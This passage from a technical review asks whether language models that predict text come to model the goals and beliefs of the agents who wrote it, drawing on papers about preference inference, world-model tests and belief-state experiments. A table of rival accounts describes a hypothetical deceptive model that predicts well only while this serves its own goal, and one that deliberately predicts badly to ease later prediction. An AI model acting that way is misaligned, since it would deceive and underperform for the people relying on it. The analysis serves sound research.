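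For the bettor who left early, by contrast, a record of at most 2 bits saved 2.81 bits on a single bet. Simply giving him even odds used an extra 0.45 bits per bet on average, so the record is still worth keeping once $\beta$ exceeds about 4.5. Lossy compression tends to preserve an agent's beliefs where they make a large difference to behaviour, and to drop small differences between individuals.

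The two-types example also becomes less extreme if a record serves more than one prediction. If the same writer answers twenty such questions independently, knowing the type saves about 0.05 bits in total, and the threshold for $\beta$ falls to about 9. A novel or a long conversation may contain hundreds of remarks by one person, so even slight differences between people can become worth recording. Ordinary training also puts no explicit penalty on the information the state holds, so there is no agreed value of $\beta$ to compare with these thresholds. But log loss in ordinary training still counts a difference by its effect on the average forecast, however much is at stake, so knowing the type would save the same 0.0026 bits on a single question even if "yes" meant agreeing to help the thief.

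### Goals and beliefs that behaviour leaves open

An observer who knows a person's policy $\pi$, meaning what she would do in every situation, can predict her perfectly but may still be unable to tell what she wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split her behaviour into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The reward function scores each action in each situation and represents what she wants. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and includes all her rationality, biases and mistakes. A planner and reward function fit her policy if $p(R) = \pi$.

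Every policy is consistent with every reward function, because some planner ignores the reward and produces that policy anyway. A guard who raises the alarm whenever she sees a thief may want the diamond she guards to be safe and act sensibly. She may instead want it to be stolen, but always choose the worst way to achieve that. Or she may want nothing and just be following a rule.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that a preference for simple explanations doesn't exclude the strange ones. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Given the simplest pair that fits the guard's behaviour, a short instruction recovers the policy by applying $p$ to $R$. Another short instruction turns this policy into a planner that follows it whatever the reward. Combined with a reward of zero everywhere, this planner also fits the guard's behaviour, and the program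 for the new pair is hardly longer than the program for the simplest one.

Reversing her goals is just as cheap. Let $-p$ be the planner that does with any reward function what $p$ does with its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

For every explanation in which the guard wants to protect the diamond, there is another of almost the same length in which she wants to lose it. These results assume a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as "apply" and "negate" are short. A contrived language could give any chosen pair the shortest description.

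Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that the explanation people would find reasonable is considerably longer than the shortest one, but here they offer informal arguments instead of a proof. They point out that human biases take a lot of detail to specify, that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple method for working out goals from behaviour. None of this shows that a shorter explanation exists. Human behaviour is complicated, and if it comes from goals and imperfect planning, a program with those parts may be the shortest that produces it. A similar argument would count against finding laws of physics, since one could always replace them with a single "law" that lists every event. This objection does not rule out reversed goals, because they are almost exactly as simple as the original ones.

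Reversed goals may matter less, though, to the question of what a predictor contains. Suppose a network has a number that is high when the guard wants to protect the diamond, and later layers use that number to predict her actions. Reversing the number's sign and adjusting the later layers to match would leave the network's predictions unchanged, and it would still have a separate record that works as a goal. The ambiguity would matter only to someone trying to read the goal from that record. The explanation with no goals is the more serious rival, because it predicts equally well without such a record. But it has to specify the whole policy in some other way, and if the policy covers many situations, generating it from a goal may be the most compact way to specify it.

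Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that people often agree about one another's goals because they share assumptions that do not come from observing behaviour. People constantly write about what others want, so a predictor trained on human writing may have to learn those assumptions. That would give it reason to represent the goals people attribute to one another, whether or not those goals drive their behaviour.

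Beliefs are also hard to determine from behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an agent that always chooses the best action according to its own causal model of the world. They assume that this model correctly predicts each action's effects in the environment where people have observed the agent, and ask what this implies about the agent's choices in a new environment.

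In the paper's main example, an AI system chooses between treatments A and B for five equally common kinds of patient. During the observations, only two of these kinds ever have a certain blood pressure. Doctors then want to use the system on patients whose blood pressure another drug holds at that value. The observations don't show what the treatments would do for the other three kinds at this blood pressure, so the system's model could contain almost anything about them. In one model that fits all the observations, A would succeed for 20% of patients and B for 80%. In another, A would succeed for 80% and B for 40%. The system would choose B under the first model and A under the second, and nobody could tell from its past behaviour which model it has.

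Bellot and colleagues calculate how far the evidence narrows this down. For a simple case like this one, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, observers can rule out treatment A if

$$P_B(\text{success}, z) > P_A(\text{success}, z) + 1 - P_A(z),$$

where $z$ is the new blood pressure and the subscript is the treatment given during the observations. The left side assumes that B would fail for everyone who did not already have this blood pressure, and the right side assumes that A would succeed for all of them. If B still comes out ahead, every model that fits the observations favours it. Here the left side is 0.4 and the right side is $0.2 + 1 - 0.4 = 0.8$, so observers cannot rule out A. They cannot rule out B either. In the system's own estimate, B's advantage in success rate could be anywhere from $-0.4$ to $0.8$.

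Observing the agent in several environments can narrow such ranges, and so can knowing which causes are at work. If observers know only that the environment has changed, and not how, past behaviour rules out nothing. These limits apply to every predictor that learns from behaviour alone, including one that simulates the agent. They restrict what compression can force a predictor to learn, because data that fit two sets of beliefs equally well cannot favour the true set. But they do not show that the predictor will not represent the agent's beliefs at all. Predicting behaviour in new situations requires some assumption about the agent, and a causal model of the agent's beliefs is one way to supply it.

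### Accurate predictors without a coherent model

Experiments can show whether trained networks learn something less than a model of what produces their data. To test this, Vafa and colleagues in 2024 converted Manhattan taxi rides into directions and trained transformers to predict the next turn. Some models learned from shortest routes, others from shortest routes with varied travel times, and others from random walks through the streets. By the usual tests, all of them seemed to have learned the map. Nearly every predicted turn was legal, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection more than 90% of the time.

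The models did worse on stricter tests. Two routes that reach the same intersection, with the same destination still ahead, should allow the same continuations. The model trained on shortest routes met this condition for only 10% of the places tested, and the random-walk model for 50%. The map that researchers reconstructed from the random-walk model's directions contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Replacing 1% of the shortest-route model's turns with random legal ones also reduced its share of valid routes from 99% to 69%.

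The test of matching continuations is severe because a single mismatch among 30 sampled continuations counts as a failure, so a model with a good map could score badly if it made occasional slips. To check this, Vafa and colleagues added errors to directions from the true map at the random-walk model's error rate. The map they reconstructed from these directions was much closer to the real one, so random slips do not explain the result. The test also depends on the probability a continuation needs to count as allowed. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) treats such thresholds as a weakness and proposes a method that doesn't need them.

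A stronger reply is that the failures depend on the training data. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when random turns replaced half of its choices. In the board game Othello, Vafa and colleagues compared a model trained on championship games with one trained on artificially generated games. The championship model failed to recognise when two openings led to the same position, while the model trained on artificial games recognised this in 98% of cases and played legally after almost any disturbance. The random-walk model was also trained on about 40 times as many tokens as the shortest-route model. But a model trained on shortest routes with varied travel times, using 14 times as many tokens as the shortest-route model, was no better at recognising equivalent routes, which suggests that variety matters more than quantity.

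This is a problem for the first position, because purposeful agents tend to produce less varied data. Skilled players avoid most legal moves, and drivers with a destination avoid most legal turns. A predictor can exploit these regularities without learning the whole board or map. Goals make behaviour easier to predict, so they may reduce the need to model the world the agents act in.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, later tested what models carry over to new tasks. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until its predictions were almost perfect, then trained it on a small number of examples to predict the force on each planet. A model that had learned Newton's laws should have needed little further training, since the force follows from the masses and the distance. But the formulas that best described the transformer's answers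 were nonsensical and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law each time.

In the same paper's Othello test, a model given further training to reconstruct the board often got pieces wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The model had kept enough of the board to predict which moves were legal. A predictor that looks only one step ahead would be expected to merge boards that allow the same next moves.

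These tests measure how a network adapts to a new task, which is not quite the same as how it makes its original predictions. It might use the right quantities to predict orbits but store them in a form that is hard to reuse in further training. Vafa and colleagues chose this approach because, in their view, a model of the world should be useful for more than one task.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure with orbits to the network's design. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and at first treated the bins as unrelated symbols, so it had to learn which positions were close together. It learned this poorly, and without reliable distances it could hardly work out gravity. Liu and colleagues gave a transformer continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep its errors from building up. With a long record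 of past positions, it learned to fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue the curve, as Kepler did. They report that when they restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed a representation of the force, as in Newton's theory.

Both versions are coherent models of an orbit, but only the second follows how the motion arises from moment to moment. Limiting how much of the past was available favoured the second version because, over short intervals, a planet's last two positions are enough to determine the next. But what a person does next may depend on much earlier events. If a guard's answer depends on something she saw twenty pages earlier, shortening the text available to a language model could remove the evidence about her beliefs instead of forcing the model to represent them.

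## The case that predicting an agent takes more than simulating it

Supporters of the third position hold that predicting an author is different from doing what the author does, and often harder, because the predictor has to infer things the author already knows.

### A writer who prints the hash first

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, gives the example of text that lists hashes, each followed by the string it came from. A hash function quickly turns a string into a scrambled number, and a good one is extremely hard to reverse. The writer picked a string, computed its hash and printed the hash first. A predictor reading from left to right receives the hash before the string, so to predict the string it has to reverse the function, which the writer never did.

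Suppose the writer picks at random from $2^{20}$ strings, about a million, and each has a different hash. A predictor that can reverse the hash function needs no bits to encode the string, while one that can't needs 20. Simulating the writer helps little, because the simulated writer would pick its own string, whose hash would match the printed one about once in a million attempts. The predictor could rerun the simulation until the hashes matched, but it would have to compute about a million hashes, while the writer computed only one.

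A simulation of the writer would be good enough to forge a list of hashes, each followed by the string that produced it, because a forger can pick any string, hash it and print the hash first. Yudkowsky makes this point with generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce samples that a second network can't tell from real ones. A predictor, however, has to give a high probability to the string that this particular writer picked.

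His other examples include products of two large primes followed by their factors, and the results sections of scientific papers, which depend on how an experiment turned out. He also distinguishes making a mistake from predicting one. An actress who knows someone well enough to guess their mistakes can play them convincingly without being prone to those mistakes herself. He concludes that language models are predictors, not imitators or simulators, and that it would be surprising if they came to think like humans.

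Many participants in the forum discussion accepted that the training task leaves room for improvement beyond human ability, and in the comments on *GPTs are predictors not imitators* Yudkowsky explained that this was the claim he meant to defend. His conclusion about how the models think is harder to support, because a loss function can reward an ability that training never produces. One participant imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, yet a network could win a third of its games by guessing. Similarly, if the network can't reverse the hash with the computation it has, training will leave it giving every string the same probability and incurring the 20 bits of loss.

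The need to predict mistakes does not count against simulation either. Simulation can be the more obvious way to predict systematic mistakes, as with the bettor who settles on his answer early, and random mistakes are unpredictable anyway. A prediction task also does not by itself imply an alien way of thinking. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* points out that at the level where a language model predicts the next token, a person predicts the next sense-datum.

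Two participants in the discussion disagreed about what a network would learn from such lists. One expected it to learn to undo a very weak hash, and so do more than simulate the writer. The other expected it to resort to simulation when the hash was strong, and proposed varying the strength to measure how far a model is a predictor or a simulator. In the example above, researchers could measure how many of the 20 bits a model recovers at each strength.

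Success would be informative because the network would be computing something the writer never computed. Failure would be ambiguous, since a network that gives every string the same probability has neither reversed the hash nor simulated the writer. The test would work best with hashes that the network has enough computing power to reverse, but that take more work to reverse than to compute. Training a second network on the same pairs with the string first would show whether a network can learn the forward function. The participants proposed the experiment but reported no results.

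Another test suggested in the discussion is easier to apply to ordinary text. It compares a model's direct prediction of how a news story will turn out with its prediction of a person reasoning step by step about the outcome. If the second method gives better answers, part of the model's ability comes from reproducing human reasoning steps. But the model writes those steps out, so the result would not show that the network goes through them internally when it answers directly.

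### Not knowing who is speaking

Even without hashes, a predictor has to make an inference that the author does not. It seldom knows who is writing or what that person has seen, so the best forecast averages over the possible agents $a$:

$$P(\text{next}\mid\text{text})=\sum_a P(a\mid\text{text})\,P(\text{next}\mid\text{text},a).$$

The bettor who may leave early shows what this involves. The predictor has again seen all seven flips, but now it is equally likely that he left after the third flip and that he stayed for all seven. He bets heads with probability 1/4 if he left and 27/28 if he stayed. The best forecast is the average, about 0.61, although neither version of him bets heads that often. If he then bets tails, the probability that he left rises to

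$$\frac{3/4}{3/4+1/28}=\frac{21}{22},$$

and the forecast of heads for his next bet falls to 0.28. The bettor knows whether he left the room, so he never has to do this calculation.

Yudkowsky thinks this inference can be the hardest part of the task. A person can make up the last word in a string of nonsense words without effort, but a predictor would need a remarkably detailed picture of that person to give the word a probability of 20% in advance. No system with realistic resources is likely to manage that, but milder cases are common. In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) compare a language model's training to overhearing conversations that switch every few minutes to another year, place and set of speakers. A sentence in which a woman draws her sword and calls for the death of heretics might come from a history book, a fantasy novel or someone playing a video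 game, and a good predictor has to allow for all three.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a capable model must represent an author's surroundings as well as the author, because what people write depends heavily on their surroundings. They expect the model to represent the author's immediate environment in detail and more distant things roughly, because each further detail improves the prediction less.

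A predictor could still simulate each candidate agent and average the results. Simulation would then supply one term of the formula and inference the other. The predictor could also learn to compute the average directly, without simulating each candidate. But a predictor that simulated only one agent would predict badly whenever the text left the agent's identity unclear.

### When the predictor's own output counts as evidence

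The same updating can go wrong when the predictor generates the actions. Suppose a program uses the forecast of 0.61 to draw the next bet at random and gets tails. Nobody chose tails, so the bet isn't evidence of what anyone saw. The predictor still updates as if the bettor had chosen it, raising the probability that he left to 21/22. In an invented story this harmlessly keeps the character consistent, but it does harm when the hidden fact concerns the real world.

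Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, illustrate the problem with an expert trader who can tell whether a share is about to rise or fall. The expert buys before a rise, sells before a fall and always makes a profit. A model learns from records that show the trades and profits but leave out what the expert knew. Rises and falls are equally common, so it correctly gives buying and selling a probability of one half each. It also correctly predicts a profit after either, since

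$$P(\text{profit}\mid\text{buy})=\sum_o P(o\mid\text{buy})\,P(\text{profit}\mid\text{buy},o)=1,$$

where $o$ is the coming rise or fall. The expert buys only before a rise, so $P(\text{rise}\mid\text{buy})=1$.

If the model now trades by sampling from its own predictions, its purchases are independent of the share price. The correct probability of a profit is one half, calculated using $P(o)$ instead of $P(o\mid\text{buy})$. The model still predicts a profit every time, as though its purchases were based on the expert's information. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues called such errors auto-suggestive delusions. More data of the same kind would not help, because the model already predicts the expert perfectly.

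Douglas and colleagues suggest that language models make some false statements because they treat their own guesses as evidence. A model that is unsure who wrote a research paper might guess "Maxwell". In the training data, people who named an author usually had a reason to, so once the name is in the text, the model may repeat it with more confidence.

Their remedy is to train the model further on its own actions and their real consequences. For the trader, the new data would contain as many losses as profits, so the model would learn the correct probability of one half. They tested this with a small transformer and a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The correct settings of ten switches never changed, while the other five varied from game to game. The experts in the training data always knew these settings, so the model learned to expect success even after its own guesses. Further training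 on its own attempts, labelled with their outcomes, reduced a measure of this false confidence from 1.39 to 0.18, but raised its success at opening the lock only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

A predictor can also be wrong about which agent will take the later actions. In another game from the same paper, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. If the training data come from players who choose at random, those players win a quarter of their games after a first diamond and half after a first heart, so only one in three winning games starts with a diamond.

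A model asked to play like a winner copies these proportions and starts with a heart two times in three. If it started with a diamond, it would then choose two more and be certain to win, because every winner who started with a diamond chose two more. Its first move suits a player who will choose at random afterwards, which the model will not do. It wins two thirds of its games when it could win them all by always starting with a diamond. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence.

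Training the model repeatedly on its own winning games also removes this error. Each round doubles the odds of a first diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1 and 4:1. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process leads to the best possible play under their assumptions, which include a finite game and a starting policy that gives every action some chance. In a tic-tac-toe experiment, two rounds raised the model's average score as first player from 0.71 to 0.83, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half. But their measure of incoherence fell after the first round and then rose above its starting value. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts a decline only in the long run. Still, the experiment is better evidence that the training improves play than that it does so by reducing incoherence.

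Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, later revised the definition to separate coherence from success. Under their definition, a policy is coherent if each choice fits the results of continuing with that same policy, even if a better policy exists. They also prove that when every action has a fixed outcome, retraining is equivalent to making the choices less random. In practice, generating several attempts and keeping the best can have a similar effect. They ran their numerical checks in small worlds with a limited number of states, so it is unclear how much of this carries over to language models.

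G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested whether language models respond differently to their own text, which the remedy seems to require. They gave Llama-3.1-70B answers that it and four other models had written to the same 20 prompts, and measured how uncertain it was about each next token. Before its training as an assistant, Llama was about equally uncertain whoever had written the text, but the assistant version was clearly less uncertain about its own. Each of the other assistant models, given all the answers, was also less uncertain about its own, so Llama's text was not simply easier to predict.

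This fits the claim that a pure predictor does not distinguish its own output from other people's. But the difference had already appeared in another model, OLMo-3, after training on example answers, with no practice on its own output, so the remedy in Douglas and colleagues' theory may not be the only way to produce self-recognition. Lower uncertainty also doesn't show that a model has stopped treating its guesses as evidence. A model could recognise "Maxwell" as its own word and become still more confident in it.

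G. and Lindsey also tested explicit recognition. They asked the Llama assistant to think of a food, began its answer with "Haggis is", and asked whether someone else had written that opening. Across five topics, the model gave probabilities of 0.56 to 0.99 that the opening had come from outside. The researchers then replaced its stored processing of the request with processing from a request to describe haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. The model apparently compares the opening with a record of the answer it was going to give. A predictor that treats all text alike would have no use for such a record. However, the prompts were simple and the models were well behind the strongest of the time.

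### Rival accounts of a language model

If a language model does more than simulate a speaker, it might be doing any of several things. Hubinger and colleagues compare the possibilities by what each would track in the world and how it would choose its output. They set aside four for highly capable models: a collection of heuristics, a model of which tokens follow which, a simulator that picks from a repertoire of humans, and an agent pursuing a proxy such as good grammar. The table lists the remaining five, with behaviour that would distinguish each from a simulator of one person at a time.

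| Account | What it tracks | How it would differ from a simulator of one person |
|---|---|---|
| Agent minimising its log loss | What the training set contains, assuming that training is still going on | It would aim at the training set even after deployment |
| Agent maximising long-run accuracy | Future prompts and their correct continuations | It might predict badly now to make later text easier to predict |
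| Deceptive agent | Whatever its own goal concerns | It would predict well only while this served its goal |
| General inductor | Any computable process that might have produced the text, weighted by the evidence | It could base predictions on a source its developers never considered |
| Predictive model of the world | A fixed physical process, such as whatever appears on certain websites from 2015 to 2022 | It would allow for how people collected the text, and would predict AI authors where they were likely |

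Hubinger and colleagues give brief reasons for dropping the other four. They reject heuristics because predicting humans should require some optimisation, a claim that supporters of the second position would dispute. They reject the human repertoire because authors depend on their surroundings. That objection applies to a model that represents only one person, but not to the view in *Simulators*, which covers whole scenes. They also doubt that theory can settle how a model turns its picture of the world into predictions, and expect that only interpretability research will.

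Kulveit and colleagues start from active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which a brain constantly predicts its sensory input and reduces its errors by changing its beliefs or by acting to make the prediction come true. In Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit gives the example of someone who expects to be holding a cup of tea but isn't yet, and who removes the error by picking up the cup.

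In this account, a language model perceives through its training text and acts through its output, which people read, publish and follow. Some of the results may end up in the training text of later models. The models of 2023 mostly lacked a fast way to learn from the effects of their actions. Kulveit and colleagues predict that as developers provide one, models will become more aware of themselves and will learn to change the world to match their predictions. The simulator view gives no reason to expect the second change, since on that view only the characters need to have goals.

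Ordinary training on fixed text gives no such incentive either. It scores each prediction separately against words that are already there, so distorting one prediction to make later ones easier would only raise the loss. Kulveit also says in the interview that the theory needs some fixed expectations, such as a normal body temperature, to explain why animals do anything useful. Without them, an active inference system would by default try to make its surroundings more predictable. Whether a language model acquires such a drive would depend on how developers feed the results of its actions back into training.

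The prediction about self-awareness has some indirect evidence. Kulveit and colleagues compare a model to a person watching dozens of security cameras, who could find themselves on the screens by waving a hand. G. and Lindsey found a form of self-recognition in models after assistant training, as one might expect if closer feedback produces it. But in OLMo-3, this self-recognition first appeared after training on fixed examples, before the model had any chance to act and observe the effects.

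## Small networks where the right internal state is known

Theory specifies what a perfect predictor has to remember, but training only lowers a network's loss, and the taxi and orbit experiments showed that a network can predict well without a coherent model. Researchers therefore test whether training produces the state that theory prescribes. They generate data whose correct predictive state they can calculate, train a network on it, and look for that state in the network's activations, the numbers that make up its internal state.

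### Calculating the right state in advance

The data usually come from a hidden Markov process, which is always in one of a few hidden states. At each step it moves to another state or stays where it is, and emits a symbol. The probabilities depend only on its current state. An observer sees the symbols but not the states, so the best forecast comes from a belief state that gives each hidden state a probability. If $\eta$ is the row of these probabilities and $T^{(x)}$ is the table of probabilities for emitting $x$ while moving from one state to another, Bayes' rule gives the new belief as

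$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, which makes the denominator the probability of seeing $x$.

Several of the experiments use a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three letters. In one version, the process stays in its current state 70% of the time and moves to each of the others 15% of the time. It then emits the new state's letter with probability 60% and each of the other letters with probability 20%. An observer who starts with no information and sees an A gives the three states probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%. If the next letter is B, these become 32%, 51% and 17%. The observer's probabilities after any sequence of letters can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. The points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

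Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter of a Mess3 process. They recorded its 64 activations for all possible inputs of up to ten letters and fitted a linear map, $b \approx Wa + c$, from the activations $a$ to the correct beliefs $b$. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal. The fit improved during training, and a map fitted to only 20% of the data also worked for new inputs. A map fitted after shuffling the beliefs among the inputs sent everything to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of the fitting.

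Mess3 is an easy test, however, because the probabilities of the next letter already determine the belief. In the version above, the probability of an A is 0.26 plus 0.22 times the probability of the first state, and the other letters follow the same formula for their own states. Anyone could calculate the belief from the output of a network that predicts well, so the network must hold it in some form. The experiment adds only the finding that a linear map can recover it.

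The same researchers also used a harder process, which repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer who joins midway has to work out where in the cycle the process is. An observer who knows that the next bit is the first in a group of three expects 0 and 1 equally, and so does one who knows that it is the second, but they differ in what they expect after that. Many of this process's 36 belief states share a next-bit prediction in this way.

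Although the network was trained only to predict the next bit, its activations kept such states apart, preserving distinctions that would matter for later predictions. Distances between the correct belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in the corresponding distances inside the network, while distances between next-bit predictions accounted for 31%. A transformer could wait to compute a belief state until it is needed for a prediction, but this one did some of the computation early. Training can favour this because later positions in the sequence can use results computed at earlier ones.

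Shai and colleagues could recover these beliefs only by combining the activations of all the layers. The last layer, which only has to support the next prediction, represented them poorly. They also cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that predicts this process perfectly although its belief states are not arranged linearly, so good prediction does not require a linear layout. They acknowledge that they did not test whether their own network uses the beliefs they found in it.

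### The same belief by a different route

Bayes' rule as written above takes the letters one at a time. Attention, the part of a transformer that brings in information from earlier positions, instead combines them all at once in a weighted sum. To see how a transformer deals with this mismatch, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined transformers with a single layer trained on Mess3. After the attention step, the activations formed a fractal that differed from the correct one. It closely matched the formula

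$$r = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \big[P(S_d \mid z_s) - \pi\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the belief before any letters arrive and $S_d$ is the hidden state at the current position $d$. Each term in the sum is the correction that the letter $z_s$ would justify if it were the only letter seen.

Adding up separate corrections gives only approximate probabilities. After A and then B, the formula gives the third state a probability of about 13%, but the exact figure is 17%. The rest of the layer, which processes each position separately, then reshapes the pattern so that it is nearly correct.

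The formula also predicts how many attention heads, or parallel copies of the attention step, the network needs. If $x$ is the probability of moving to each of the other states, a letter's influence is multiplied by $1-3x$ at each step, which is 0.55 in the version above. When $x$ is more than one third, this factor is negative and the influence changes sign at each step, because the process tends to leave its current state, so evidence for a state becomes evidence against it one step later. A single attention head has only positive weights, so it can't produce these alternating signs. As expected, networks with one head got the geometry wrong and predicted worse, and adding a second head fixed both problems. This is stronger evidence for the account than a good fit alone. However, the networks were very small, and the formula fitted less well when each state emitted its own letter less than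 about 20% or more than about 60% of the time.

These networks computed almost the same beliefs as a reasoner who updates after every letter, but without following the same steps. Finding the correct belief state inside a predictor therefore does not show whether it simulates anything.

### Several processes in one stream

Showing that a network tracks beliefs about one process doesn't show whether it keeps separate records when several processes run at once. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five independent processes side by side, three of them Mess3 and two of another kind. They gave each of the 432 possible combinations of symbols its own token, so nothing marked a token as having parts.

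Each process has a three-dimensional state. A joint belief about all five processes varies in $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only $5 \times 2 = 10$. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the transformer's activations. The activations for different processes also lay in nearly perpendicular directions, so in principle one could change one belief without changing the others. Networks with 480 activations per position, enough to hold the full joint belief, behaved similarly, so the main network's limit of 120 does not seem to explain the result.

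Separate records lose no information here because the processes are independent. To test whether networks would form separate records even when these lost information, the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones. Each token is then evidence about either all five processes or none, and the observer can't tell which. This links the observer's beliefs about the processes, so separate records can no longer capture them exactly. At every noise level, the networks' representations still shrank to about ten dimensions within the first few hundred training steps. With heavy noise, the representations later expanded and the networks predicted better, but with 20% noise they stayed close to ten dimensions.

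The training loss did not penalise using more dimensions, and the wider networks had room for them. The preference for separate records must therefore come partly from the network's design and the way training adjusts it. This weakens one argument for the first position, since finding separate records does not show that a shortage of memory produced them. Recurrent networks also tended towards separate records, though less clearly in some sizes and designs. As with Mess3 alone, each process's belief corresponds exactly to a prediction of its next symbol, so these experiments can show how networks arrange information but not whether they remember more than the next prediction requires.

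### Agents that respond to each other

The processes in Ehrlich and colleagues' experiments are agents that respond to each other's actions. Each agent is a transducer, a machine that receives the other's action $x$ and, with probability $T(y, r' \mid x, r)$, emits an action $y$ and changes its hidden memory from $r$ to $r'$.

An observer who sees every action and starts with independent beliefs about the two agents loses nothing by keeping those beliefs separate, because the joint belief always remains their product:

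$$\eta^{R,S,X} = \eta^{R} \otimes \eta^{S,X}.$$

Here $R$ is the memory of the agent that acts first in each round, $S$ is the second agent's memory, and $\otimes$ means multiplying every probability on the left by every probability on the right. $X$ is an action that the second agent chose in the previous round. The observer sees $X$ only together with the first agent's response.

A general joint belief over $R$, $S$ and $X$ has $|R||S||X| - 1$ dimensions, where $|R|$ is the number of values $R$ can take, and likewise for $S$ and $X$. Separate beliefs, one over $R$ and one over the pair $(S, X)$, have $|R| + |S||X| - 2$ dimensions in total. With three memory states per agent and three actions, the joint belief has $27 - 1 = 26$ dimensions and the separate beliefs have $3 + 9 - 2 = 10$.

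In the main experiment, one agent was a Mess3 process and the other a two-state process. The symbol each agent received from its partner selected which version of its own process ran next. A linear map recovered the correct beliefs about both agents from the last layer of a trained transformer. On sequences not used to fit the map, $R^2$ was at least 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit.

Training accounts for only part of that figure. When the agents swapped roles, the same method already gave an $R^2$ of at least 0.83 on a network with random weights, probably because such a network passes along enough information about recent symbols for a linear map to reconstruct much of the belief. Training raised the fit to at least 0.998. The remaining error is a better measure of what the network learned, and it fell by a factor of 40 to 280 during training. A map to beliefs taken from shuffled sequences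 had almost no predictive power.

Keeping separate beliefs saves more dimensions as the number of agents grows. Ehrlich and colleagues also trained networks on a version of the game of telephone, in which each agent's output goes to the next agent in a ring. With three or more agents, the networks used the number of dimensions that separate beliefs would need, give or take one. For five agents, a joint record would have needed 124 dimensions to account for 95% of its variation, about eleven times as many as separate beliefs would.

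### Changing one agent's record

To test whether the network uses these records, the researchers replaced the belief about one agent in the network's activations with one from a different sequence and left the belief about the other agent unchanged. Because they knew the process exactly, they could calculate what an ideal observer would predict with this mixture of beliefs. The edits closed about 98% of the gap between the original prediction and the ideal one. Moving the belief only part of the way shifted the prediction by a corresponding amount, which suggests that the network represents the belief as a graded quantity rather than having memorised a list of cases.

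The edits worked only when the researchers changed the activations along the right directions. A probe predicts beliefs from activations, but changing the activations along some of the directions it finds had little effect on the output. The researchers had to fit the reverse relationship, predicting the activations from the beliefs.

They edited the activations at the last position, after the last layer, when the only remaining step was to turn them into probabilities. So the results are good evidence that the network's output depends on separate records, but they don't show that the network uses its current record to compute the next one.

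The method also failed for one kind of agent, based on a two-state process that emits a 1 only when it resets. When this agent came second, the edits closed 90% of the gap for its own record and 74% for its Mess3 partner's. When it came first, they closed 69% for its own record and −41% for its partner's, meaning the edited prediction was further from the target than the original. A modified edit that avoided disturbing the other record raised the −41% only to 14%. In all the other loops, the basic edit closed at least 96% of the gap. The failure remains unexplained; the two agents' records did not overlap unusually in these loops.

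### When some actions are hidden

Separate records are exact only if the observer sees everything that passes between the agents. Ehrlich and colleagues tested this with two agents that each had five memory states and three possible outputs. When the observer saw both agents' outputs, 8 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the correct beliefs. When one agent's outputs were hidden, about 22 were needed. The visible agent still responded to the hidden outputs, so evidence about one agent's memory was also evidence about the other's.

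Trained networks showed the same pattern. Their activations used 16 dimensions on average when both agents were visible, and 27 or 28 when one was hidden. Hiding either agent increased the number in all five versions of the process, but in one case by only two dimensions. The researchers found no consistent difference when they counted the dimensions needed for 80% of the variation.

Writing about people resembles the case with hidden actions, because a story leaves out most of what its characters see and say to each other. Suppose the guard in the vault story looks away from the monitor just as the thief arrives. The thief may have been lucky, or he may have bribed her in a conversation the story never mentions. A predictor that becomes more confident of the bribe has to change its beliefs about both characters together, and two separate records could not express that connection. The small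 networks favoured separate records early on, even when these lost information, so a language model might plausibly keep them as an approximation. But separate records would usually not offer the advantage of saving memory without losing information.

### Whether the separate parts are agents

Suppose that researchers did find two separate records in a language model, which they could alter one at a time. It would be tempting to conclude that the model had recognised two agents. The feedback universality theorem of Ehrlich and colleagues rules out that inference, because it allows one to describe any two streams of data, $x$ and $y$, as two agents responding to each other. The proof begins by splitting the probability of each new pair:

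$$P(x_t, y_t \mid \text{past}) = P(y_t \mid \text{past})\; P(x_t \mid y_t, \text{past}).$$

The first factor is a rule for producing $y$ from what has happened so far, and the second is a rule for producing $x$. We can call each rule an agent. An agent may have to remember the entire past, but the theorem sets no limit on memory.

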